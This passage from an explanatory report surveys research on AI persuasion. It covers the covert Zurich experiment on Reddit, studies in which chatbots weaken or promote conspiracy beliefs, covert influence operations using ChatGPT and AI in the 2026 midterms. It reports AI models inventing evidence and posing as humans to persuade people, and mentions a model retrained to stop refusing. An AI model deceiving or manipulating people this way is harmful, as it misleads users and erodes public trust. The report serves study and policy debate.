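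Individual consent would not have resolved every ethical problem, because thousands of other people could read the comments. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the experiment had harmed the forum, since its members may no longer trust that they are debating with people. Sen and colleagues compare such research with medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, in which doctors must also keep the infection from spreading to others. The presence of other people's bots would not have entitled the researchers to add more. But if the forum already had bots, as it may well have, its members' trust was already misplaced, and the experiment exposed that weakness as well as adding to it.

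The researchers' main defence was the importance of the subject. Propagandists can run the same kind of accounts without asking an ethics committee, and platforms need to understand the threat. This defence deserves some weight because the experiment showed that AI accounts could take part in a moderated forum for four months and collect more than a hundred deltas. According to the draft, no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. The experiment's estimates of persuasiveness are less valuable because of the missing posts and the lack of a randomised human comparison. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, made a similar objection, saying that "bad science is bad ethics" and calling the project's quality "more than dubious".

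The university and the moderators also disagreed about what to do with the results. The university thought the findings were worth having once the experiment was over. The moderators wanted them to stay unpublished so that other researchers would have less to gain from copying the method. Neither side was fully satisfied, because the draft and the comments still circulate, and Jaidka and Ahmed have since used the comments to study how covert AI accounts argue.

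### Realism with consent

The moderators contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's test, which used a downloaded copy of the forum and deceived no one. However, that test could not show whether anyone would change their mind. Most alternatives also give up some realism to avoid deceiving people, but some are more realistic than OpenAI's test.

Researchers can ask people to accept deception in general before deceiving them in a particular study. The recruitment website Prolific asks users when they sign up whether they would join studies that involve deception. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, a study approved by ETH, a different Zurich institution, reports that 87 per cent agree. Many had answered months earlier, so they were unlikely to be thinking about deception during the study. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* recruited people in this way and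 told some of them that the chatbot they were talking to was human. This is close to the central deception of the Reddit experiment, but these participants had agreed to join studies that involve deception.

Debriefing can correct false impressions. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants consented to talk to a chatbot without knowing it had a hidden incentive. The researchers excluded extreme or illegal topics and told all participants afterwards what the incentive was. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained consent in their experiments with debaters and canvassers without telling participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

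These were still short, paid sessions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* comes closest to ordinary use. Its 3,160 participants agreed to use a new chatbot. They knew they might encounter persuasive information, but not that it would concern a universal basic income. Over the eight weeks, four in ten of the people assigned the persuasive version never encountered the topic, which a single arranged conversation could not have revealed. That group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, so some participants may have sensed the attempt to persuade them.

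That study weakens the claim that covert influence can be tested only on people who have not consented. But its participants knew they were talking to an AI, whereas the Reddit accounts posed as people. A closer substitute for the Reddit experiment would be a forum whose members agree that some comments during a certain period will come from AI. This warning might make them more suspicious and reduce the measured effect. Researchers could estimate the reduction by varying how prominent the warning is.

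*Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes a Reddit study in which the researchers identified their accounts as research bots in the account profiles but not in each post. They acknowledge that some people may not have noticed the disclosure, and recommend clearer labels in future.

### What has changed since

The Zurich committee said it would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. Reddit has refined its automated tools for detecting similar activity, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Neither step sets a general rule for researchers elsewhere.

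Published guidance is now clearer, at least for studies that use chatbots. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) advises researchers to tell participants they will be talking to a language model, and to get explicit approval from an ethics committee before concealing this. The Zurich team could claim to have met the second requirement, so its value depends heavily on whether the committee's conditions are binding. Jaidka and Ahmed want future guidelines to include consultation with communities and an explicit ban on impersonating identities in places where people debate.

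Field experiments on Reddit without individual consent have continued in a milder form. For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), Oda, Makovi and colleagues gave small symbolic awards to users between April 2025 and January 2026, with approval from the London School of Economics. Some awards came from an account identified as a bot and others from one that looked human. The researchers excluded forums about politics and mental health, and screened out posts on sensitive subjects elsewhere.

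Their study still involved some deception. A message might praise a user's "clear reasoning and logic" or "moral intuition and integrity", but the researchers had assigned the reason for the award at random. An undeserved compliment is far less likely to hurt anyone than a fabricated account of rape. The researchers also did not profile users to tailor the messages or argue with them about their beliefs.

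## Conversations that weaken or strengthen conspiracy beliefs

Most of the experiments described so far measured how much a model could change people's opinions, usually on policies about which reasonable people disagree. Because most conspiracy theories are false, researchers studying them can also test whether the change left people better informed. Two sets of experiments by overlapping teams found that AI models can talk people out of conspiracy theories, and that many models can talk people into them about as effectively.

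### Talking people out of a theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The model then received the participant's reasons and rating, and tried to change their mind over three exchanges lasting about eight minutes. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. A control group talked to the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

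Belief dropped by about 20 per cent, equivalent to a fall from 80 to 64 on the scale. Compared with the control group, the drop was 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. It was only 5.8 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound in their conspiracy beliefs. This is surprising given the British results, where more than half of the shift in political attitudes had disappeared after a month. Perhaps people keep hearing both sides of a political question, but few who have heard a detailed case against a Kennedy assassination theory ever hear a reply to it.

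A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true and one as misleading. A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret drug experiments. The AI did not reduce their belief, though there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

### A correction and several replications

In 2026 the journal Science attached an expression of concern to the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still show a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original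 version. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

The finding that conversations with chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs looks sound, though the size of the effect varies. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points in one experiment and 14.6 in another. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a separate team found that belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by only 7 points.

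*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Although few facts were available, conspiracy belief fell by about 7 points relative to a control group, and fell more than it did among people who read a list of the known facts. People who had talked to the AI about the Trump shooting were also less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt two months later, but the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting in Michigan.

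### Talking people into a theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could strengthen conspiracy beliefs as well as weaken them. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for the theory or against it. In every study except the third, the model was allowed to invent evidence.

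| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
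| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

For both versions of GPT-4o that could lie, the difference between how much they strengthened and weakened belief was small enough to be chance. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model argued for the theory in 97 per cent of conversations when the researchers told it to. The study had no control group, but beliefs in the control groups of earlier experiments had barely changed.

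The averages do not show that large shifts were more common after debunking. In the first study, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory mostly persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to give it up altogether.

Participants nevertheless rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking AI's, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the misleading one.

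When the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told the participant afterward that it might have used false information. A new instance of GPT-4o then read the conversation and rebutted the false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Conditions were nearly ideal because the correction came within minutes and addressed the exact claims each person had heard. A propagandist's audience would be unlikely to get such a correction, and a belief held for months may be harder to change.

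### Accuracy, refusal and sharing

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and had no detectable effect on its ability to debunk them. Part of the reduction came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which it was told to promote the theory but failed to, often arguing against it instead. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations and rose by a little under 8 points in the rest. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to these failures to comply, but the figures suggest that GPT-4o being less persuasive in the remaining conversations mattered at least as much.

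Those 8 points are a reason not to rely on fact-checking alone, because a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context, which is called paltering. For example, it might truthfully report that the US government once ran secret experiments on its citizens, then invite the listener to draw conclusions about vaccines.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from the other models in the fourth study. When told to promote a theory and allowed to lie, it complied in 21 per cent of cases, argued against the theory in 63 per cent and refused in 16 per cent. The researchers describe this as almost entire refusal, which understates how often it complied. On average, belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was told to convince, so using it for propaganda without checking its replies would have backfired. All the models in the study now have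 successors, which may behave differently.

The fourth study also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. Promotion had much less effect. Willingness to share a supportive post rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be due to chance, and did not clearly change with Gemini.

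People may worry about their reputations when they post something doubtful, even if they find it plausible. The posts were hypothetical, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on belief. But it suggests that testing belief alone could overstate how far a model's falsehoods would spread.

### Why a high score can penalise good uses

If a health agency's chatbot reduces parents' doubts about the HPV vaccine by 12 points and a campaign group's chatbot increases them by 12 points, a test that measures only the size of the shift gives both the same score. The same persuasive ability can help a teacher correct a misconception, and it helped Claude raise money for Save the Children in the donation experiment.

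OpenAI's 2023 scale graded how persuasive a model was, regardless of purpose, so a model that was excellent at debunking conspiracy theories could in principle have scored too high for release. Google DeepMind's threshold, as written, largely avoids this problem because it requires additional expected harm at severe scale. However, the company's trials still measure how much the model sways people.

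A developer could pass a persuasion test most easily by making its model less informative, but that might also make the model less useful. In *Just the Facts*, researchers told an AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, and it reduced belief by only 3.8 points.

This objection doesn't show that persuasive models are safe, since knowledge of biology is also useful and can still be dangerous. But in biology, developers can try to block a fairly narrow set of dangerous requests. Harmful and beneficial requests for persuasion can look almost identical, so any safeguard needs a way to tell them apart.

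### Judging the means

One proposal is to assess a model by how it changes people's beliefs, regardless of how much they change, so that it would fail for manipulation but not for rational persuasion. The debunking results give this some support, since an AI instructed to inform people did as well as one instructed to persuade them.

The AI that promoted conspiracy theories also presented what looked like evidence, and the people talking to it had little chance to check it during the conversation. Someone reading the transcript would have to know which claims were false.

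A benign conversation can also fail such a test. In the conversations about the two shootings, one of the AI's arguments was that unfounded theories "disrespect the victims and their families". Google DeepMind's automated judge might count that as an appeal to guilt.

Asking people to examine their reasons can weaken ordinary beliefs as well as conspiracy beliefs. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* tested a chatbot that introduced no facts and only asked people about their reasons and doubts. It weakened conspiracy beliefs, as did reflection without a chatbot. Reflection weakened ordinary beliefs about as much, including the belief that spicy food is good for the metabolism. The researchers praise the method for respecting autonomy, but warn that malign actors could use it against true beliefs. A chatbot that only asks parents why they trust vaccines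 might leave them trusting vaccines less. The method also had no significant effect on the most conspiracy-minded participants, whom policymakers most want to reach.

### Judging the truth

Requiring models to be truthful would deal with invented evidence, and in the experiment with GPT-4o even a one-paragraph instruction helped. The requirement would not stop paltering unless someone also judged whether the overall conclusion was true.

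Judging whether a conclusion is true or false is easy for a flat Earth and harder for many other claims. Participants in the 2026 experiments discussed the claim that the moon landings were faked, but also the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which many scientists treat as an open question. In the days after the Trump shooting, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. The AI adapted by stressing the uncertainty and asking more questions, which is a reasonable way to discuss an unsettled event, but an assessor could not yet have marked its conclusions as true or false.

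Some persuasion is about questions with no factual answer, such as whether someone should give 20p or 80p to a charity. Most of the disagreement over a tax isn't about facts either.

Someone also has to decide what counts as true. When GPT-5.2 argued against its operator's instructions, OpenAI's training in effect overrode them. Few people would object to this when the subject is chemtrails, but they might well object if a model did the same on immigration, because one company's view would then reach everyone who used its models.

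### Judging the user's interests

A model might instead be acceptable if it leaves people better off by their own standards. Their immediate reactions are a poor guide to this. Some participants in the 2024 study thanked the AI for finally making sense of their theory, but participants in the 2026 study gave higher ratings to the AI that misled them. A developer that trained its model to please users could therefore reward conversations that mislead them.

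A better question is whether people keep the new belief once they learn how the model persuaded them. The fourth study came close to testing this by giving every participant a corrective conversation, whichever side they had heard. The correction reversed the effects of promoting the conspiracy but preserved the effects of debunking it. This is a promising test for factual beliefs, though the correction came from another AI, which might be mistaken.

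Users' interests can also conflict with other people's. Donors to Save the Children end up poorer, and parents who vaccinate a child partly protect other families. A rule that allowed only persuasion in the listener's interest would forbid some appeals that most people admire. A broader rule would require someone to weigh one person's interests against another's, and a developer has no obvious authority to do that for millions of users.

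### Measuring willingness and restricting deployment

Propensity tests avoid some of these disputes. Testers can give models plainly false claims and count how often the models agree to promote them. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed in 97 per cent of conversations, Grok 4 in 94 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro in 88 per cent, all far above GPT-5.2's rate. A model that often agrees to promote false claims can still be excellent at debunking them.

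Testers could also use the 2026 design to measure a model's persuasiveness separately for true and false conclusions. A threshold could then apply only to the model's ability to convince people of falsehoods. Neither test would work for contested policies, or for a bank that wants customers to choose a five-year account, because testers would have no agreed falsehood to use.

Willingness is also easier to change than ability. The research organisation FAR.AI made the version of GPT-4o without safeguards by retraining the model to stop refusing. Anyone who can retrain a model may be able to do the same, so a low propensity score applies only to the version tested.

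A regulator could avoid judging every conversation by restricting who may deploy persuasive chatbots. It might license health services and registered charities, much as AI developers relax biology restrictions for vetted researchers. However, far more organisations have an ordinary reason to persuade people than to handle dangerous viruses. A government that runs a vaccination campaign may also run a propaganda campaign, and would probably be among the first to get a licence. The developers of the questioning chatbot add that even well-meaning deployers "might themselves be mistaken about the truth".

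### Covert persuasion for a good cause

Some persuaders with good aims may be tempted to hide their use of AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, belief fell by 13.8 points relative to the control group among people who thought the chatbot was a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker, compared with 7.9 points among people who knew it was an AI. A health agency could use this result to justify lying, on the grounds that the lie would spread fewer false beliefs than it removed.

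The European Commission's guidelines leave some room for benign covert influence, as in their example of subliminal help for smokers. On the view that manipulation wrongs people regardless of its outcome, a good result isn't enough to justify it. There is also a practical risk that parents who learned the friendly social worker was software would distrust the agency's next message, even if it came from a real social worker.

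The benefit of hiding an AI's identity is also uncertain. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that debunking worked about equally well whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the debunking effect, though the experiment could not rule out a moderate reduction.

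Costello and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI accounts could reply to people who share conspiracy theories on social media. If those accounts hid that they were AI, they would repeat part of what made the Zurich experiment on Reddit objectionable. Accounts labelled as AI could make the same arguments, though they might be somewhat less persuasive on health topics.

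## Influence operations and political campaigns that use AI

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, since a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Most persuasion experiments skip the first step because the researchers pay people to take part. AI is evidently good at persuading people who have agreed to listen. Propagandists and political campaigns have now tried it on people who haven't, and their results bear on whether AI-powered influence is limited by the quality of its content or by access to an audience.

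### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. It found them through the misuse investigations it continued after it stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the operators promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" and gives a street address in Israel.

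The operators used AI for a fairly small part of the work. They used ChatGPT mainly to write posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram advertising the institute's articles. Some posts appeared under the institute's name and others under accounts posing as ordinary readers. The operators also used ChatGPT to reply to real Substack users, typically asking them to follow the institute, and told it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. One operator generated German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and kept asking for summaries of their activity in Russian.

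Little of the institute's own content came from ChatGPT. The institute claimed on its website that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration governance, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The site also published reports on a "sovereignty index" that was flattering to Russia. OpenAI says its models produced neither the articles nor the reports. One article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the German nickname for that coalition, so someone had probably machine-translated the article from Russian.

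Typical posts got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels had larger audiences, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A dozen channels of that size would have 120,000 to 240,000 followers in total, but would reach fewer people if some followers were fake or subscribed to several channels.

OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations on six levels. Category Three operations appear on several platforms and show some signs of reaching real people outside their own accounts. The rating reflects how far material spreads, which is easier to observe than whether anyone believes it. A post that thousands of people on several platforms read and dismiss could rank above one that persuades a few hundred members of a single forum.

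The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that the institute listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Meta, which took down related activity on Facebook and Instagram, found that the operators had also tried to plant fabricated papers by invented authors on academic websites. The institute disputes the allegations and says it operates in Israel and publishes original research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*. OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

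A lack of good writing does not seem to have limited the operation, since the operators could copy competent scholarship for free. They put much more effort into looking authoritative but still attracted few readers. OpenAI considers the infrastructure more significant than the audience, since the operators could have expanded it over time.

### Other operations, and a partial counterexample

Earlier operations did worse. OpenAI has published reports on influence operations since 2024, and Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

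OpenAI has continued to find influence operations that use AI. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a content farm linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduced that report, notes that operators usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and that one Chinese operator used more than one AI model. An operator banned by one developer may therefore just switch to another developer's model.

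Tadepalli also cites an investigation by the Midas Project, which found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, and he may be right, but he bases this on impression rather than measurement.

These cases are a biased sample because investigators can describe only the operations they catch. OpenAI sees what people do with its own products, so its reports would miss an operator running an open model on a private computer. Successful covert operations may also be harder to find than clumsy ones. The record supports the view that AI does not make influence easy, but it can't show that no AI operation has worked.

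The closest thing to a counterexample is the covert University of Zurich experiment on Reddit, whose accounts collected more than a hundred deltas in four months with AI-written arguments. Unlike the Burke Institute, these accounts had a ready audience, because they posted on a forum where people ask strangers to argue with them.

Fraud also needs a much smaller audience than politics. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, partly through an automated chatbot. A few dozen victims might make such a scam profitable, while an operation meant to change a country's policy has to reach many voters or a few leaders.

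### Conversations with voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion during real election campaigns, in trials published in Nature in December 2025. They randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief conversations moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they had liked less. Chatbots supporting the opposing candidate had this effect on both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters before the 2024 American presidential election.

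Simon reports that the conversations also changed candidate preferences more than traditional video ads do, and Tadepalli puts the effect at several times that of a typical political ad. As in the British study, most of the persuasion seemed to come from facts and evidence. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that chatbots can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when told to be truthful, because their knowledge varies by subject. A campaign could therefore mislead voters without telling its chatbot to lie.

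Nature Asia also cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might not carry over to a real campaign. The elections were real, but researchers had assembled the audience.

### The cost of changing one mind

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to account for the cost of finding an audience. They first ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to one group that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay, while another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with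 real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the ads did at least as well.

AI compares less favorably here than in the election trials, perhaps because the subjects differ. Voters already know a great deal about presidential candidates, so they learn little from another ad, whereas a good ad about college fees may be the first argument they have heard on the issue.

Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of persuading one person outside a survey:

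cost per persuaded person = cost per contact ÷ share of contacts persuaded

Political practitioners said that a thousand views of a YouTube ad cost about $50 during the 2024 campaign, or 5 cents each. If one viewer in 2,000 permanently changes their mind, each persuaded person costs $100. To estimate the cost of chatbot conversations, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to an AI, with a $1 reward in one version. They also priced conversations on Prolific.

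| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed share persuaded | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad without a reward | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

The ranking depends on an assumption that strongly favours the chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an ad's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. The median answer was 14 per cent. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, because campaigning often has minimal effects in the field and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They didn't reduce the chatbots' effect. With the median answer, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded person, and the cheapest chatbot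 would cost more than six times as much.

This choice makes sense for estimating how serious the threat from chatbots could be, but it doesn't show that they are cheaper than ads. The chatbot cost estimates are probably too low, since the researchers found that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta. Simon cites the estimates when he calls AI persuasion "dirt cheap", at least in theory, but only the AI itself is that cheap. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, which was less than 2 per cent of the total when people were recruited through Meta, and nearly all the money went on finding people willing to talk.

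Finding people willing to talk to the chatbot was also difficult. Of 8,253 Meta users who saw the ad with the reward, 73 (under 1 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing this ad to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 under the 1 per cent assumption, or nearly 300,000 using the experts' median.

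The researchers call these people persuaded voters but measured support for a policy on college fees, so none of the figures is the cost of winning a vote for a candidate.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 such ads by May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 by early September and put spending on them at just under $80 million. In October, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) put spending at $137 million and reported that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The final total was $187 million, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated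 ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 per cent of the ads.

The Wesleyan Media Project considers its count of political ads that use AI too low. It finds ads through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, so it will miss an ad whose AI footage looks real and carries no label. The spending totals also mostly measure what campaigns paid to run the ads, and AI doesn't lower the price of airtime even though it can make a video cheaper to produce.

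*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that, after heavy losses, Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use AI. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (fabricated videos of real people), won his Senate race in Texas. Tadepalli adds that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

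This is evidence against a large effect but little evidence about a small one. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads, and in a year when the polls missed by four points, nobody could detect a shift of a few tenths of a point. An AI-made video is also a poor test of what the persuasion experiments measured, because it can't answer a viewer's objection and its script may be no better than any other ad's.

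AI text messages are a closer match, because voters can reply. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using these messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a Democratic-aligned group hired the company Convos to text more than a million voters in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race. Convos trains its chatbots on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points.

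Most voters seem to ignore these campaign texts. One campaign that Tadepalli cites got replies from only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted, and some of those replies were presumably requests to stop. Of the people who replied, 10 to 20 per cent stayed engaged for an hour or more. People in the political texting business disagree about AI, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Some expect it to be revolutionary because it can answer voters' questions and gather data on their concerns, while others consider campaign texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

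### Reach multiplied by effect

Tadepalli and Simon both conclude that the main constraint on these campaigns is getting messages to people. A political message competes for attention with everything else on people's phones. Those who disagree most firmly have the least reason to start a conversation with a chatbot. Platforms can ban fake accounts, as Reddit did after the Zurich experiment. Even among people given the persuasive chatbot in the eight-week trial of stealth persuasion, four in ten never encountered its topic.

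In a hypothetical electorate of one million, 2 per cent of people, or 20,000, each have one conversation with an AI. It shifts their attitudes by 12.9 points, the average that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their experiments with debaters and canvassers, and nobody else is affected.

average shift = share reached × average effect = 0.02 × 12.9 ≈ 0.26 points

In the same experiments, the effect had shrunk to 1.9 points after five to ten months. By then, the average shift across this electorate would be about 0.04 points (0.02 × 1.9).

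The next table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Share reached | Effect (points) | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 12.9 | 0.26 |
| Human persuaders in place of the AI | 2% | 7.3 | 0.15 |
| Highest effect estimated in the British study | 2% | 15.9 | 0.32 |
| After five to ten months | 2% | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| Ten times the reach | 20% | 12.9 | 2.58 |
| A tenth of the reach | 0.2% | 12.9 | 0.03 |

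Because the formula multiplies its terms, doubling the reach matters as much as doubling the effect. But reach can vary far more. A campaign might talk to one voter in a thousand or to half the country, while the measured effects of good human persuaders and the best AI differ by a factor of about two. Reach therefore matters most, followed by timing, because the effect of a conversation in the last week of a campaign has less time to fade before the vote. The model's persuasive skill, which developers test, matters least.

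AI can still increase reach indirectly by removing the need for staff. At 14 minutes each, 20,000 conversations would take human canvassers nearly 4,700 hours, while a model could hold them for about $1,000 at the 2025 price. But the campaign would need to find 20,000 people willing to talk. At the response rate of the Meta ad with a reward, it would have to show the ad to about 2.3 million people, more than twice the electorate. If it texted people instead and 1.7 per cent replied, it would have to text about 1.2 million.

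A shift in attitudes also doesn't necessarily change votes. A voter whose rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 33 will probably still vote for his rival, and one whose rating rises from 70 to 83 was going to vote for him anyway. The vote count changes only if people switch candidates or change their minds about whether to vote. The 12.9 points measure opinions on policies, and a voter may come to agree with a candidate on one policy but still reject him over the economy or his character.

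### Three replies to the distribution argument

One reply is that chatbots already have a very large audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six popular assistants had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Whoever controls such a chatbot doesn't have to buy ads to start a conversation. A hidden slant would probably persuade less than an open argument, since eight weeks of stealth persuasion had a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. But if 30 per cent of voters used a slanted chatbot and it moved them by 1.3 points (a tenth of 12.9), the average shift would be about 0.39 points, more than in the starting case above.

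This reply is sound, but it applies to those who control what a model tells its users. The developer has that control, and a government with power over the developer, or an intruder who altered the model, might have it too. The Burke Institute's operators could use ChatGPT to write posts, but they had no say in what it told anyone else. Tadepalli sets aside a related case, in which an AI controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations. Distribution remains a serious obstacle for an outside propagandist.

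Another reply concerns swarms of accounts that imitate a consensus. A reader may ignore one stranger who opposes export controls but hesitate when fifty seem to agree. A swarm could also help solve the distribution problem, because many platforms promote posts that get many reactions, and fake reactions might earn a post some real readers. Experiments with a single conversation measure neither effect. Chen and colleagues accept that flooding social media may be more cost-effective than the chatbots they studied.

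So far there is little evidence that swarms work. The operations that replied to their own posts tried a crude version and gained no real following. More capable models could give each account a consistent personality and maintain it for months, and detection is unreliable, since Reddit users apparently failed to notice the Zurich accounts. Of the three replies, this one most challenges the idea that better AI does nothing to solve the distribution problem, but it is largely a prediction.

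The last reply is that small effects decide close races. Suppose that one in twenty of the 20,000 people in the hypothetical electorate switched from one candidate to the other. Chen and colleagues found a lasting effect of this size on a policy question, but it is a generous guess for a choice between candidates. The 1,000 switches would change the margin by 2,000 votes, because each one subtracts a vote from one side and adds it to the other. If everyone voted, the margin would change by 0.2 percentage points, enough to overturn a result of 50.05 to 49.95 per cent but not one of 51 to 49.

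Such results do happen, but almost anything could decide a race that close, including the weather or an extra week of canvassing. A campaign also can't know in advance which races will be that close, so it has to pay for conversations in many places where they won't change the result. Its opponents can use the same models, which would cancel out some of the gain, but the lopsided spending on AI-made ads in 2026 suggests that the two sides may not adopt them at the same pace.

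## Manipulation without a malicious user: an AI agent and AI companions

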